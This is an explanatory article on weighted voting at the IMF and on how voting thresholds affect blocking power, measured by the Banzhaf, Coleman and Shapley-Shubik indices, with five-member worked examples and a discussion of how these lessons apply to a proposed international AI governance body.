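# Voting thresholds and blocking power in an international AI body: the Banzhaf index and the example of the IMF

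## Weighted votes, thresholds and blocking: the IMF's rules and the question for AI

In weighted voting, the members of an organisation hold different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes when its supporters' share of those votes reaches a set threshold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has worked this way since the 1940s, giving more votes to countries that put in more money. Some proposals for an international AI body would similarly tie votes to investment. If countries with unequal votes make decisions on AI safety, does the threshold change who can block a decision?

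Weighted voting for AI exists only in proposals, but the IMF has used it for decades under public rules. The IMF applies several thresholds to the same set of votes, so the effect of the threshold can be seen with everything else fixed. It is also a fairly typical case. *Lit review of some international organisations*, an online survey, places weighted voting mostly in development banks and commodity organisations. It reports that powerful states join these bodies more readily, while weaker states face a higher risk of exploitation and compliance tends to be lower. These are loose patterns across bodies with very different jobs, but the first explains why weighted voting appeals to people designing an AI body, which could do little without the countries that lead in AI.

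### Two boards

Each of the IMF's 191 member countries appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. Together the governors form the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, which keeps constitutional matters for itself. According to *How Does the IMF Make Decisions?* (IMF, 2024), the governors approve increases in members' financial subscriptions, create or cancel special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's reserve asset and unit of account), admit and expel members, and amend the founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement. They normally meet once a year. They do most of their voting by mail-in ballot, according to the IEO, the IMF's own evaluation office.

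Nearly everything else goes to the Executive Board, whose 25 Directors meet several times a week, according to the IMF. They review members' economies, settle policy and choose the Managing Director, who chairs the Board and votes only to break a tie. Some countries elect a Director alone, but most do so in groups, and the Director must cast all of a group's votes as a unit.

That last rule affects which countries can block a decision. In *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, the economist Dennis Leech (2002) gives the example of Italy, which had 3.3% of the votes in 1999, while the Director from Italy cast 4.27% on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. The smaller countries in that group could try to persuade their Director, but they could not cast their own votes differently. At the Board of Governors, every country casts its own votes, so it is easier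 to work out which countries can block a decision there.

### Where the votes come from

The word "quota" has two meanings in studies of IMF voting. At the IMF, a quota is a member's financial subscription. In voting theory, it is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. Leech warns readers of this in a footnote, while the economist Dóra Gréta Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, keeps "quota" for the voting rule and renames the subscriptions "voting weights". Calling the subscription the "IMF quota" and the voting rule the "threshold" avoids the confusion.

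A member's votes have two parts. Under the Articles of Agreement, the IMF sets aside 5.502% of all votes and divides them equally among the members; these are the basic votes. The rest depend on the IMF quota, at one vote for every SDR 100,000. With 191 members, a country's voting weight (its share of all votes) therefore comes to:

voting weight = 5.502% ÷ 191 + 94.498% × (the member's IMF quota ÷ the sum of all IMF quotas)

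The first term, the share from basic votes, is about 0.029% for every member. The IMF lists the American quota at SDR 82,994.2 million, which yields 829,942 votes. Petróczy puts the country's voting weight at 16.49%, which implies about 5.04 million votes in total and roughly 1,450 basic votes per member. Basic votes therefore add less than 0.2% to the American count. A hypothetical small country with a quota of SDR 10 million would get 100 votes from its quota and about 1,450 basic votes.

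Each IMF member used to have a fixed 250 basic votes. Leech reports that as quotas grew, basic votes fell from over 14% of the total in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999, even though many new countries had joined, each adding 250 votes. The IMF proposed the present rule in 2008 as part of a reform package, partly to give low-income countries more of a voice. The rule fixes basic votes as a share of the total, so growth in quotas can no longer reduce it, but the share is still well under half of what it was in 1956.

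How large should a country's IMF quota be? The IMF has a formula for this, agreed in 2008 and still the IMF's (2025) current one. The IMF's *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021) gives it as:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a three-year average that gives 60% weight to market exchange rates and 40% to purchasing power. Openness adds up what a country receives from and pays to the rest of the world, mainly through trade and income, over five years. Variability measures how far a country's receipts and capital flows swing around their trend, as a rough sign of how likely it is to need help. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The exponent of 0.95 slightly reduces large shares relative to small ones, and the IMF then rescales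 the results to add up to 100%. On data through 2017, the weighted sum for the United States is about 16.3%, which becomes 14.9% after these two steps.

But the formula only guides the allocation. In that update, the United States held 17.4% of IMF quotas, above the formula's 14.9%. China held 6.4%, less than half of its calculated 13.4%, and this gap accounted for about 53% of the total difference between calculated and actual shares. Members have to vote to close such gaps, and any change in quotas needs 85% of the total votes. The IMF (2023) adds that no member's quota can change without its consent.

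Even an agreed increase can take years. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% rise in IMF quotas, which then needed the consent of each member. In *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, Ranck and Smith of the Bretton Woods Committee write that the Trump administration requested American approval in its budget for fiscal year 2026. The IMF's page on the United States still showed the old quota alongside economic forecasts from July 2026. The delay makes little difference to blocking as long as every quota eventually rises by the same 50%, because members' shares would stay the same.

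The IMF also adjusts members' votes in certain decisions on the use of its money, giving active lenders more weight and active borrowers less. A member gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that the IMF has sold, on balance, to other members, and loses one for every SDR 400,000 it has drawn itself.

### Which decisions need which threshold

Unless the Articles provide otherwise, both boards decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. The exceptions need 70% or 85%, and IMF (2016) lists the main financial ones in a table. The list below combines that table with the text of the Articles. Its last column is calculated from a membership of 191.

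| Threshold | Share of what? | Decisions | What it takes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Votes cast | Anything without a special rule, including the choice of Managing Director | Half of the votes cast |
| 70% | Total votes | Interest charged on IMF credit; interest rate on SDRs; postponing a repayment; method of valuing the SDR; paying out general reserves; suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% of total votes |
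| 85% | Total votes | Changing IMF quotas; allocating SDRs; selling gold; changing the principle behind the SDR's value; changing the number of Directors; suspending certain Articles in an emergency | More than 15% of total votes |
| 85%, plus a majority of governors | Total votes, and heads | Expelling a member | More than 15% of total votes, or 96 governors |
| 85%, plus three-fifths of members | Total votes, and heads | Amending the Articles | More than 15% of total votes, or 77 members |
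| All members | Heads | Amending the right to leave, the rule that a member must consent to changes in its own quota, or a similar protection for its currency's par value | Any one member |

The IMF's documents express shares as percentages of "total voting power", where the table uses "total votes". In those documents, "voting power" means the number of votes, which is voting weight.

The second column matters because a threshold on votes cast and a threshold on total votes treat absent members differently. Suppose that governors with 80% of the total votes take part in an ordinary decision. A little over 40% of the total is then enough to pass it, because absent members aren't counted. If the threshold is 85% of the total votes, the proposal fails at the same turnout even if every participant supports it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

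Quorum rules limit the first effect. A meeting of the Board of Governors needs a majority of the governors, holding at least two-thirds of the total votes, so an ordinary decision needs the backing of more than a third of the total. Members with more than a third of the votes could also stop a meeting from doing business by staying away. A meeting of the Executive Board needs a majority of its Directors, holding at least half of the total votes. Leech ignores the difference between votes cast and total votes because the aim is to study the rules, not how often members turn up. That seems reasonable for the IMF, but it would be less so for a body whose members often abstain.

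In an emergency, the IMF's Executive Board needs 85% of the total votes to suspend certain Articles, but only a majority of the total votes to end the suspension early. The two thresholds make it harder to leave the normal rules than to return to them.

Amendments to the Articles need a double majority, of votes and of countries. Three-fifths of the 191 members must accept, which means at least 115, so any 77 can block an amendment. Those 77 could be the smallest countries in the IMF. Their basic votes would come to about 2.2% of the total, and their IMF quotas might add little, which would make them irrelevant under any of the purely weighted rules. The requirement for enough countries does seem to matter in practice. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, 113 members had accepted an amendment on the IMF's investment powers when it took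 effect. The rule then required exactly 113, so the number of countries was apparently the last condition to be met.

### Who can block

A proposal passes only if the members supporting it have a combined weight of at least the threshold, q. If a group with a combined weight of b refuses to support it, the others hold 100% − b, and the proposal fails if that is less than q. A group can therefore block a proposal whenever b is greater than 100% − q, and a single member with that much weight has a veto.

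The United States has 16.49% of the votes, and the other 190 members together have 83.51%. The others cannot reach a threshold of 85% without the United States, so it has a veto over decisions that require 85%. They can reach thresholds of 70% and 50% without it, so it has no veto there. Low turnout would not give it a veto over ordinary decisions either. With the smallest permitted quorum, the United States would have about 25% of the votes cast at a meeting of governors and about 33% at the Executive Board, both less than half.

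Changing the threshold can therefore change who is able to block a decision, even if no one's votes change. The United States has a veto at any threshold above 83.51%, but not at or below it. The present threshold of 85% is only 1.49 points above that figure, and the IMF raised it from 80% in 1969 to preserve the American veto.

No other country comes close to having a veto. Japan is next, with 6.14% of the votes. Other members can still block a decision at 85% if they act together. Japan, China and Germany, for example, have 17.53% between them by Petróczy's figures, which is enough. At 70%, blocking takes a much larger alliance, and even the United States, Japan and China, with 28.71%, would need another partner.

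The blocking rule also helps explain why the IMF's quotas have drifted so far from its formula. The formula gives the United States a calculated quota share of 14.9%, which translates into about 14.1% of the votes. Because that is under 15%, the United States would lose its veto if members applied the formula in full, at least on the 2017 data. But applying the formula means changing quotas, which takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block the change.

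Something like this may have happened in 2020, when the IMF closed its 15th review of quotas without an increase. The Bretton Woods Project, a critical group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, connects this to American opposition. According to its *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance*, an increase would likely have shifted votes towards China, and the United States saw no need for one. This account of American motives comes from a critic, but no proposal to change quotas could have reached 85% without American support.

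The IMF hardly ever votes. The Executive Board normally looks for consensus, and the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund* let the chairman of the Board of Governors judge the sense of a meeting without a formal vote. Leech argues that the formal rules still shape the consensus, because countries bargain knowing what would happen if they did vote. Any governor's right to insist on a formal vote supports this argument. A member that could block a proposal has much less reason than other members to settle for a compromise it dislikes. It is hard to tell from outside how strong this effect is, since the Executive Board generally does not publish its discussions.

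### Votes without influence

A member either has a veto or does not, and most members of most organisations do not. Members without a veto may still differ greatly in how often their votes change the outcome. Leech separates voting weight, the share of votes a member holds, from voting power, its ability to change the outcome. The IMF's own vocabulary does not distinguish the two, yet a member can hold votes and still have no ability to change the outcome.

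The standard example is Luxembourg. Before 1973 it had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and Leech notes that this vote could never make any difference. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could decide the outcome only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

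Luxembourg therefore had no power, despite holding almost 6% of the votes. A threshold of 13 would have given it some power without changing its vote. The three large countries together had 12 votes, so they would have needed one more. Luxembourg could have supplied it, turning a losing group into a winning one. Voting theorists call such a case a swing, and the Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting its swings.

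## How the Banzhaf index measures voting power, and why it can hide a veto

A member has a swing when the group supporting a proposal wins with that member and loses without it. If the threshold is q and the member has w votes, this happens when the other supporters hold at least q − w votes but fewer than q. An easy way to count swings is to list the winning groups and check which members each group needs to win.

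The count leads to two measures, where n is the number of members:

Banzhaf index = the member's swings ÷ the swings of all members

absolute Banzhaf measure = the member's swings ÷ 2^(n − 1)

Each of the other n − 1 members can vote yes or no, so there are 2^(n − 1) combinations of their votes. The absolute measure is the share of these combinations in which the member decides the outcome. It equals the probability that the member would decide the outcome if every other member voted by tossing a fair coin. The Banzhaf index compares members with each other by scaling their absolute measures to add up to 100%.

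The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose published the first systematic measure of this kind in 1946. According to the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, the founding of the United Nations evidently prompted the work. Penrose started with how often a voter is on the winning side, but this overstates voting power because even a powerless member will be on the winning side half the time by luck. The six members of the Council of Ministers, for example, could vote in 64 ways. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, calculate that Luxembourg got the outcome it voted for in 32 of them and France in 42. Penrose later settled on twice the success rate minus one, which removes the effect of luck. Luxembourg then scores 0 and France 5/16, the same as their absolute Banzhaf measures.

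Most researchers overlooked Penrose's work for decades, and several rediscovered parts of it. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, did so in 1965. The Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should count equally, and Banzhaf was criticising weighted voting as a way to achieve this. He only compared the number of combinations in which different legislators could change the outcome. Later researchers turned these counts into an index that adds up to 100%. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman, apparently unaware of both Penrose and Banzhaf, proposed measures of how easily a body can act and how easily a member can stop it.

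### Five members and three thresholds

Take a body in which members A, B, C, D and E hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 of the 100 votes, and suppose that a proposal needs 67. Nine groups have enough votes:

| Winning group | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 77 | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 73 | A, B, E |
| A, C, D | 67 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 92 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 88 | A, B |
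| A, B, D, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 75 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | A |

In the group of A, B and E, for example, the total falls below 67 if any member leaves, so each has a swing. When all five members support a proposal, only A can make it fail by leaving. Counting the swings in the last column gives 9 for A, 5 for B, 3 each for C and D, and 1 for E, or 21 in total. A's Banzhaf index is therefore 9/21, or 42.9%, and its absolute measure is 9/16, or 0.56.

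The same count at thresholds of 51 and 85 gives the results below, with the number of swings in brackets.

| Member | Votes | Index at 51 | Index at 67 | Index at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50.0% (12) | 42.9% (9) | 28.6% (4) |
| B | 25 | 16.7% (4) | 23.8% (5) | 28.6% (4) |
| C | 15 | 16.7% (4) | 14.3% (3) | 14.3% (2) |
| D | 12 | 16.7% (4) | 14.3% (3) | 14.3% (2) |
| E | 8 | 0% (0) | 4.8% (1) | 14.3% (2) |

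At a threshold of 51 votes, A needs only one of B, C and D to pass a proposal, while those three must all agree to pass one without A. Any of the three can give A the votes it needs, so B's 25 votes give it no more power than D's 12. E has no power because it would have a swing only if the other supporters held between 43 and 50 votes, and no combination of the other members has a total in that range.

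A threshold of 67 brings power much closer to vote share. Each member's index is within about 3 percentage points of its share of the votes, whereas at 51 the gap is 10 points for A and 8 for both B and E. At 85 the gaps widen again. A proposal then needs A, B and any two of the other three, so A has no more power than B, and C has no more than E.

Listing groups works for five members, but not for the IMF, where the 190 other countries can vote in about 10^57 ways. Programs can count how many groups have each possible total instead. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, build on a standard method, which multiplies together a factor of (1 + x^w) for each of the other members, where w is that member's votes. In the result, the number in front of x^k is the number of groups with exactly k votes. Adding these numbers from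 k = q − w to k = q − 1, where w is now the votes of the member in question, gives its swings. For E at a threshold of 67, the product is:

(1 + x^40)(1 + x^25)(1 + x^15)(1 + x^12)

Its only term between x^59 and x^66 is x^65, which comes from A and B together, so E has one swing. This method works well when the numbers of votes are not too large. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, note that for arbitrary weights, even finding out whether a member is powerless is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that stays fast for every large body.

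### Power to act and power to prevent action

A threshold of 67 gives A a veto, even though it looks like a good choice for a body that wants power to follow votes. Every winning group in the first table includes A, because the other four members have only 60 votes between them. A therefore has a veto at any threshold above 60, yet its index falls from 50% at a threshold of 51 to 42.9% at 67. At 85, its index is lower still, and it keeps its veto.

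Coleman's measures make the veto visible. They use the same swings but divide them by different numbers:

power to act = winning groups ÷ 2^n

power to prevent action = the member's swings ÷ winning groups

A body's power to act is the share of all possible groups of members that are large enough to pass a proposal. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning groups that would lose if that member left, so a member with a value of 1 has a veto. Coleman also defined a member's power to initiate action, which is the member's swings divided by the number of losing groups. It measures how often the member could turn a losing group into a winning one by joining it.

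| Measure | At 51 | At 67 | At 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 16/32 = 0.50 | 9/32 = 0.28 | 4/32 = 0.13 |
| A's power to prevent action | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| B's power to prevent action | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| C's and D's power to prevent action | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| E's power to prevent action | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| A's power to initiate action | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Raising the threshold makes it easier for members to block proposals and harder to pass them. Raising it from 51 to 67 gives A a veto but cuts A's power to initiate action by almost half. Raising it from 67 to 85 gives A no further blocking power, but A must find more partners to pass a proposal, and B can now veto A's proposals.

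Leech gives an identity that ties these measures together:

absolute Banzhaf measure = 2 × power to prevent action × power to act

For A at 85, this is 2 × 1 × 0.125, or 0.25. The absolute measure is low because so few groups can pass anything, even though A can block every proposal. The absolute measure can therefore hide a veto as well, since B scores 0.25 both at 51, where it needs help to block a proposal, and at 85, where it can block any proposal alone.

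### How a veto disappears from the index

Why does A's index fall while its veto stays in place? Dividing the top and bottom of the Banzhaf index by the number of winning groups gives another way to write it:

Banzhaf index = power to prevent action ÷ average number of members with a swing in each winning group

For a member with a veto, the top of this fraction is 1, its maximum. The bottom usually rises with the threshold, because winning groups have fewer votes to spare and so need more of their members. In the example, the average winning group has 1.5 members with a swing at a threshold of 51, 2.3 at 67 and 3.5 at 85. A's index at 85 is therefore 1 ÷ 3.5, or 28.6%. The average can be far higher in a body with many members. This is how the United States can have a veto at the IMF's 85% threshold but an index of only 2.91%, by Petróczy's figures.

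At any threshold above 92 in the example, a proposal passes only if all five members support it. Each member then has one swing, an index of 20% and a veto, including E with its 8 votes. The index alone does not show whether a member has a veto. A's index is 50% at a threshold of 51, where it has no veto, and 20% at a threshold above 92, where it has one.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) treats this as a flaw in the measure itself. It sets out five conditions that a reasonable measure should meet when some members have a veto, and the absolute Banzhaf measure fails four of them. One condition concerns a winning group in which everyone has a veto. Together the members can pass anything, like a dictator, and each can stop anything alone. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that each member should therefore have at least an equal share of a dictator's power.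 A dictator's power is 1, so in a five-member body where all must agree, each member should have at least 1/5. The absolute Banzhaf measure gives each only 1/16.

Their preferred alternative, the Recursive Measure, meets all five conditions. It gives partial credit to a voter who is on the winning side without being decisive, based on how often the voter would become decisive as others dropped out. Abizadeh and Vetta both designed the measure and chose the conditions, so meeting them all is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. The Banzhaf figure of 1/16 is also correct, but it measures something narrower. It is the chance that a member's vote would decide the outcome if the other four voted by coin toss, since all four would have to vote yes.

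The Banzhaf index does not always meet an older condition from Felsenthal and Machover. If the smallest group that can win has n members, the condition requires any member with a veto to have at least 1/n of the total power. Suppose that one member has 8 votes, another has 4 and seven others have 1 each, and that a proposal needs 12 of the 19 votes. The two largest members can pass anything together, and nothing can pass without the largest, so the condition requires the largest to have at least half of the power. But it has 192 of the 396 swings, which gives it 48.5% of the power on the Banzhaf index.

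Abizadeh and Vetta reject this condition, arguing that it concerns the value of a member's vote to someone trying to buy a decision rather than the member's power over the outcome. That seems right, but it also suggests that a member with a veto could ask a high price for its support even when its index is low. The simplest way to show who can block a safety decision is to report each member's power to prevent action next to its index.

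### Comparing thresholds

The index measures each member's share of all swings, and the total number of swings changes with the threshold, so Leech warns that the index does not allow comparisons between thresholds. In the example, C's index is exactly one-seventh at thresholds of both 67 and 85, but its swings fall from 3 to 2. B's index rises from 23.8% to 28.6% even though B loses a swing, because the other members together lose a larger share of theirs.

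Felsenthal and Machover write that most users of the index, including themselves in earlier work, have made the mistake of treating it as a share of some fixed amount. They also describe a similar case from the European Union. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's absolute measure of power fell, as did that of every other existing member. Ireland's index still rose, because it had lost less than most of them.

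The index can still rank members under the same threshold and show how much more power one has than another. It can also show how a member's share of power changes between thresholds, and Leech uses it to track the American share at the IMF. But a larger share does not necessarily mean more power. The absolute measure is the right one for finding out whether a member gains or loses power when the threshold changes. Coleman's measures then show whether the change is in the member's power to block proposals or to pass them.

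Adding up members' indices does not generally give the power of an alliance. At a threshold of 67, B and C have indices of 23.8% and 14.3%, or 38.1% together. If they agree always to vote as one, they become a single member with 40 votes, and the winning groups are those that include both A and this new member. A and the alliance then each have an index of 50%, and D and E become powerless. Like A, the alliance has a veto, although neither B nor C has one alone.

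### Influence or a share of a prize?

The main alternative to the Banzhaf index is the Shapley-Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. It counts orderings of members, whereas the Banzhaf index counts groups. In each ordering, members join in support of a proposal one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's score is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

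The Shapley-Shubik index is calculated over the 120 orders in which five members can join. At a threshold of 51, it happens to match the Banzhaf index in the example. At 67, it is 53.3% for A, 20% for B, 11.7% each for C and D, and 3.3% for E. At 85, it is 35% each for A and B and 10% each for C, D and E. The Shapley-Shubik index gives members with a veto a larger share than the Banzhaf index does here, and it always satisfies Felsenthal and Machover's condition. But A's share still falls from 53.3% to 35% between 67 and 85, although A has a veto at both thresholds, so switching to this index would not solve the hidden-veto problem.

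According to Felsenthal and Machover, the two indices rest on different ideas of voting power. The Shapley-Shubik index comes from the theory of games in which the winners divide a fixed prize, and it estimates how much of the prize each player can expect. Penrose and Banzhaf were interested in influence over whether a proposal passes. In 1971, Coleman objected to the idea of a prize, arguing that a decision usually has its own consequences, which the winners cannot divide as they please.

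Leech prefers the Banzhaf index because many collective decisions concern public goods, which benefit or harm members however they voted. Leech also cites an earlier study of shareholder voting in companies, in which the Shapley-Shubik index's results conflicted with independent evidence and the Banzhaf index's did not.

Most decisions on AI safety would probably fit Coleman's description. A limit on dangerous AI systems, for example, would apply to all members, including those who opposed it. A vote on how to divide money or computer chips among members would be more like a contest for a prize, so the Shapley-Shubik index might suit it better.

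### Are all groups equally likely?

Both indices leave out what members want. The Banzhaf index gives the same weight to a group of close allies as to a group of rivals who would hardly ever vote together. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argue that power indices are a poor guide to EU decisions because they either ignore governments' preferences or add them in ways that produce unstable results. They also object that no index captures the strategic side of the EU's procedures, such as who has the power to set the agenda. Knowing every member's preferences would not solve this second problem, because a member that decides what comes to a vote can have great influence without any swings.

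In a second paper, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, they extend the criticism to the design of institutions. Researchers who know nothing about future votes may assume that all possibilities are equally likely, but the results then depend on how they divide up the possibilities. The two indices, for example, rest on different assumptions that both sound neutral. If every group of other supporters is equally likely, B's chance of deciding the vote at 67 is 0.31, its absolute Banzhaf measure. If instead every number of other supporters from none to four is equally likely, and so is every group of a given size, B's chance is 0.20, its Shapley-Shubik index.

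The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices differ in whether they assume that members tend to agree. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) describes how the mathematician Philip Straffin derived both from the probability that each member supports a proposal. A member's chance of being decisive equals the Banzhaf measure if each member's probability is drawn at random separately, and the Shapley-Shubik index if all members share one probability, drawn at random for each proposal. With a shared probability, some proposals are popular with everyone and others with no one.

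Real voters seem to move together. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the assumption of random voting against election results. If people voted by tossing coins, large electorates would produce much closer results than small ones, because chance differences would average out. The winning margin, as a share of the vote, would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit across states was a power of −0.16, so large states had only slightly closer results than small ones. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, showed a similar pattern.

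They then removed the national swings from the presidential results and randomly grouped congressional districts into imaginary states. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what random voting predicts. This is good evidence that the model fails because voters respond to the same events, not because of a quirk in the data.

Gelman and colleagues studied how citizens vote in elections and did not test how governments vote in an international body. But governments also have allies and respond to the same events, so it would be surprising if their votes were independent. The alliance between B and C shows how much this could matter, because D and E lose all their swings if B and C always vote alike, even without a formal agreement.

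Agreement between members has an even larger effect on how often proposals pass. At a threshold of 85, only 4 of the 32 possible groups can pass a proposal, so the power to act is 12.5%. But if each member independently supports a proposal with a probability of 90%, it passes about 79% of the time. A low power to act therefore shows that a body's rules are demanding, but it does not mean that most of its proposals will fail.

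This objection doesn't apply to the veto. A is in every winning group when the threshold is 67, so nothing can pass without it, however likely each group is. Similarly, whether a blocking group can stop a proposal depends only on its members' votes and the threshold, although their preferences affect whether they would want to.

### Judging rules without predicting votes

Leech, defending power indices, replies that Garrett and Tsebelis attack a straw man, because the indices are tools for designing institutions and are not meant to model behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover make the same distinction using the EU's voting rules of 1995, which gave each of the four largest members 10 votes. No one expected this to make the four equally influential, since they differed in diplomatic skill, political weight and how much they cared about each issue. The rules made them equal in the sense that people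 are equal before the law. Measuring this part of their power requires ignoring everything except the rules.

Leech has also argued that counting every combination of votes reflects each member's right to vote as it chooses. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat all members equally without treating all combinations as equally likely, because it can allow members' votes to be correlated. They do not object to judging rules without regard to current politics, but they think the assumptions should fit reality on average.

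*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment that gives the indices some support. Participants received blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The design removed most political influences other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. This suggests that the standard indices can capture the bargaining strength that comes from votes alone. The experiment deliberately excluded lasting alliances, so it cannot show how much of that strength would remain among governments that have them.

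How far to trust the index therefore depends on how stable the alliances are. *Voting in the European Union*, which uses the Banzhaf index, accepts that some groups are more likely to form than others, and considers the method more suitable for bodies in which alliances change from issue to issue. That seems a reasonable test, because voting rules can last for decades and it would be odd to design them around current alliances. But if a body is likely to have the same two camps for as long as it exists, an index that ignores them will exaggerate the power of members whose votes rarely matter in practice.

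### Adding preferences to the index

Another response to the critics is to build preferences into the index. Fuad Aleskerov and co-authors did this for the IMF in 2008, in work that Petróczy summarises. They considered how willing countries might be to form groups, given their political and economic ties and whether they are in the same region. They also allowed for the two stages of voting at the Executive Board, first within each group of countries and then among the Directors. They calculated a country's power by multiplying its influence within its group by the group's influence on the Board.

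Leech had decided against a two-stage calculation of this kind because it treats the groups as fixed when countries are free to form new ones. Leech also noted that it would require knowing how each group chooses its Director, which varies from group to group.

In 2010 Aleskerov and co-authors extended the approach, using trade between pairs of countries to estimate how willing they would be to work together. They compared a simple majority with thresholds of 70% and 85%, and found that preferences made more difference as the threshold rose, especially for smaller countries. Trade is a rough guide to willingness to cooperate, because two countries can trade heavily and still disagree about lending rules. The United States and China, for example, would look like natural partners by this measure.

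In the 2008 study, the group led by the Netherlands scored higher on voting power than the United States at a threshold of 85%. By Leech's figures, that group held about 5% of the votes in 1999, far less than the 15% that a veto requires, while the United States could block any decision at that threshold. An index that includes preferences can therefore hide a veto too. Willing partners can raise a member's score, but they don't affect whether the rest of the body can reach the threshold without that member.

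## What changing the threshold does to power and blocking at the IMF

In the five-member example, raising the threshold lowered A's Banzhaf index even though A kept its veto. The same happens to the United States at the IMF. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members of the Board of Governors at thresholds from 50% to 87%, keeping each member's votes the same. The United States has 16.49% of the votes. Its index is 23.26% at a threshold of 50%, 16.94% at 58% and 2.91% at 85%.

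Under a simple majority, the United States therefore has a larger share of the power than of the votes, and the other large countries have a slightly smaller share. Japan, for example, has 6.14% of the votes and an index of 5.54%. The pattern doesn't depend on the votes of a particular year. Leech also found it in the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55% of the votes and an index of 25.40%. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) replaced the approximations of earlier studies with exact results. Using the votes of 2015, it found an American index of 24.26% at a threshold of 50% and 2.85% at 85%.

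### What the United States gains and loses

Because the index cannot show whether a member gains or loses power between thresholds, Leech also calculated Coleman's measures for the Board of Governors in 1999:

| Threshold | US index | Japan's index | Power to act | US power to prevent action | US power to initiate action | Japan's power to prevent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
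| 60% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 65% | 11.2% | 6.9% | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 0.03 | 0.9999 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.998 |

The United States loses power overall as the threshold rises. Its absolute Banzhaf measure falls from 0.76 at a threshold of 50% to 0.43 at 60% and 0.06 at 70%. Raising the threshold above 60% adds little to its power to block proposals, which is already close to its maximum, but almost eliminates its power to get proposals passed.

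In Leech's figures, Japan's index rises until the threshold reaches about 65% and then falls, whereas Petróczy describes the curves for countries other than the United States as flat and U-shaped. Part of the rise reflects a real gain in power, since Japan's absolute measure goes up from 0.167 at a 50% threshold to 0.180 at 60%. The absolute measure then drops to 0.123 at 65%, but Japan's index keeps rising because the United States loses power even faster.

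The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted much of this in 1943, when Britain and the United States were planning the IMF. The American plan required four-fifths of the votes for some major decisions. The United States would have had about 33%, enough for a veto. Keynes, who led the British side, objected that the rule would limit America's power to make changes as much as it would increase its power to stop them, because small groups of other countries could block American proposals.

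Leech considers this objection correct and recommends that the IMF use a simple majority for everything. Leech argues that the United States should support this if it wants more influence, because its power to prevent action would still be 0.76. But that figure is an average over all the ways the other members could vote. A veto works even when every other member supports a proposal, which is when a country may need it most. A government that cares more about stopping bad decisions than about passing good ones could reasonably prefer to keep the 85% threshold.

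### The threshold that best fits the votes

Petróczy's main question is which threshold brings each member's share of power closest to its share of the votes. The answer depends slightly on how one measures the gap:

| Measure | How it works | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of the squared gaps between power and votes | About 58% |
| Manhattan distance | Sum of the gaps, ignoring whether they are positive or negative | About 58% |
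| Pearson's correlation | How close power and votes come to a straight-line relationship | 58% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Sum of the squared shares, calculated for power and for votes | 59% |
| Gini index | Average gap between two members' shares, divided by twice the average share, for power and for votes | 60% |
| Maximal ratio | Largest factor by which any member's power and votes differ | 60% |

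The Gini and Herfindahl-Hirschman indices measure inequality, so by these measures the best threshold is the one at which power is as unequal as the votes. The Gini index is 0.7644 for votes. For power, it falls from 0.7830 at a threshold of 50% to 0.7632 at 60% and 0.7338 at 70%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.0476 for votes. For power, it falls from 0.0712 at 50% to 0.0465 at 59% and 0.0291 at 70%.

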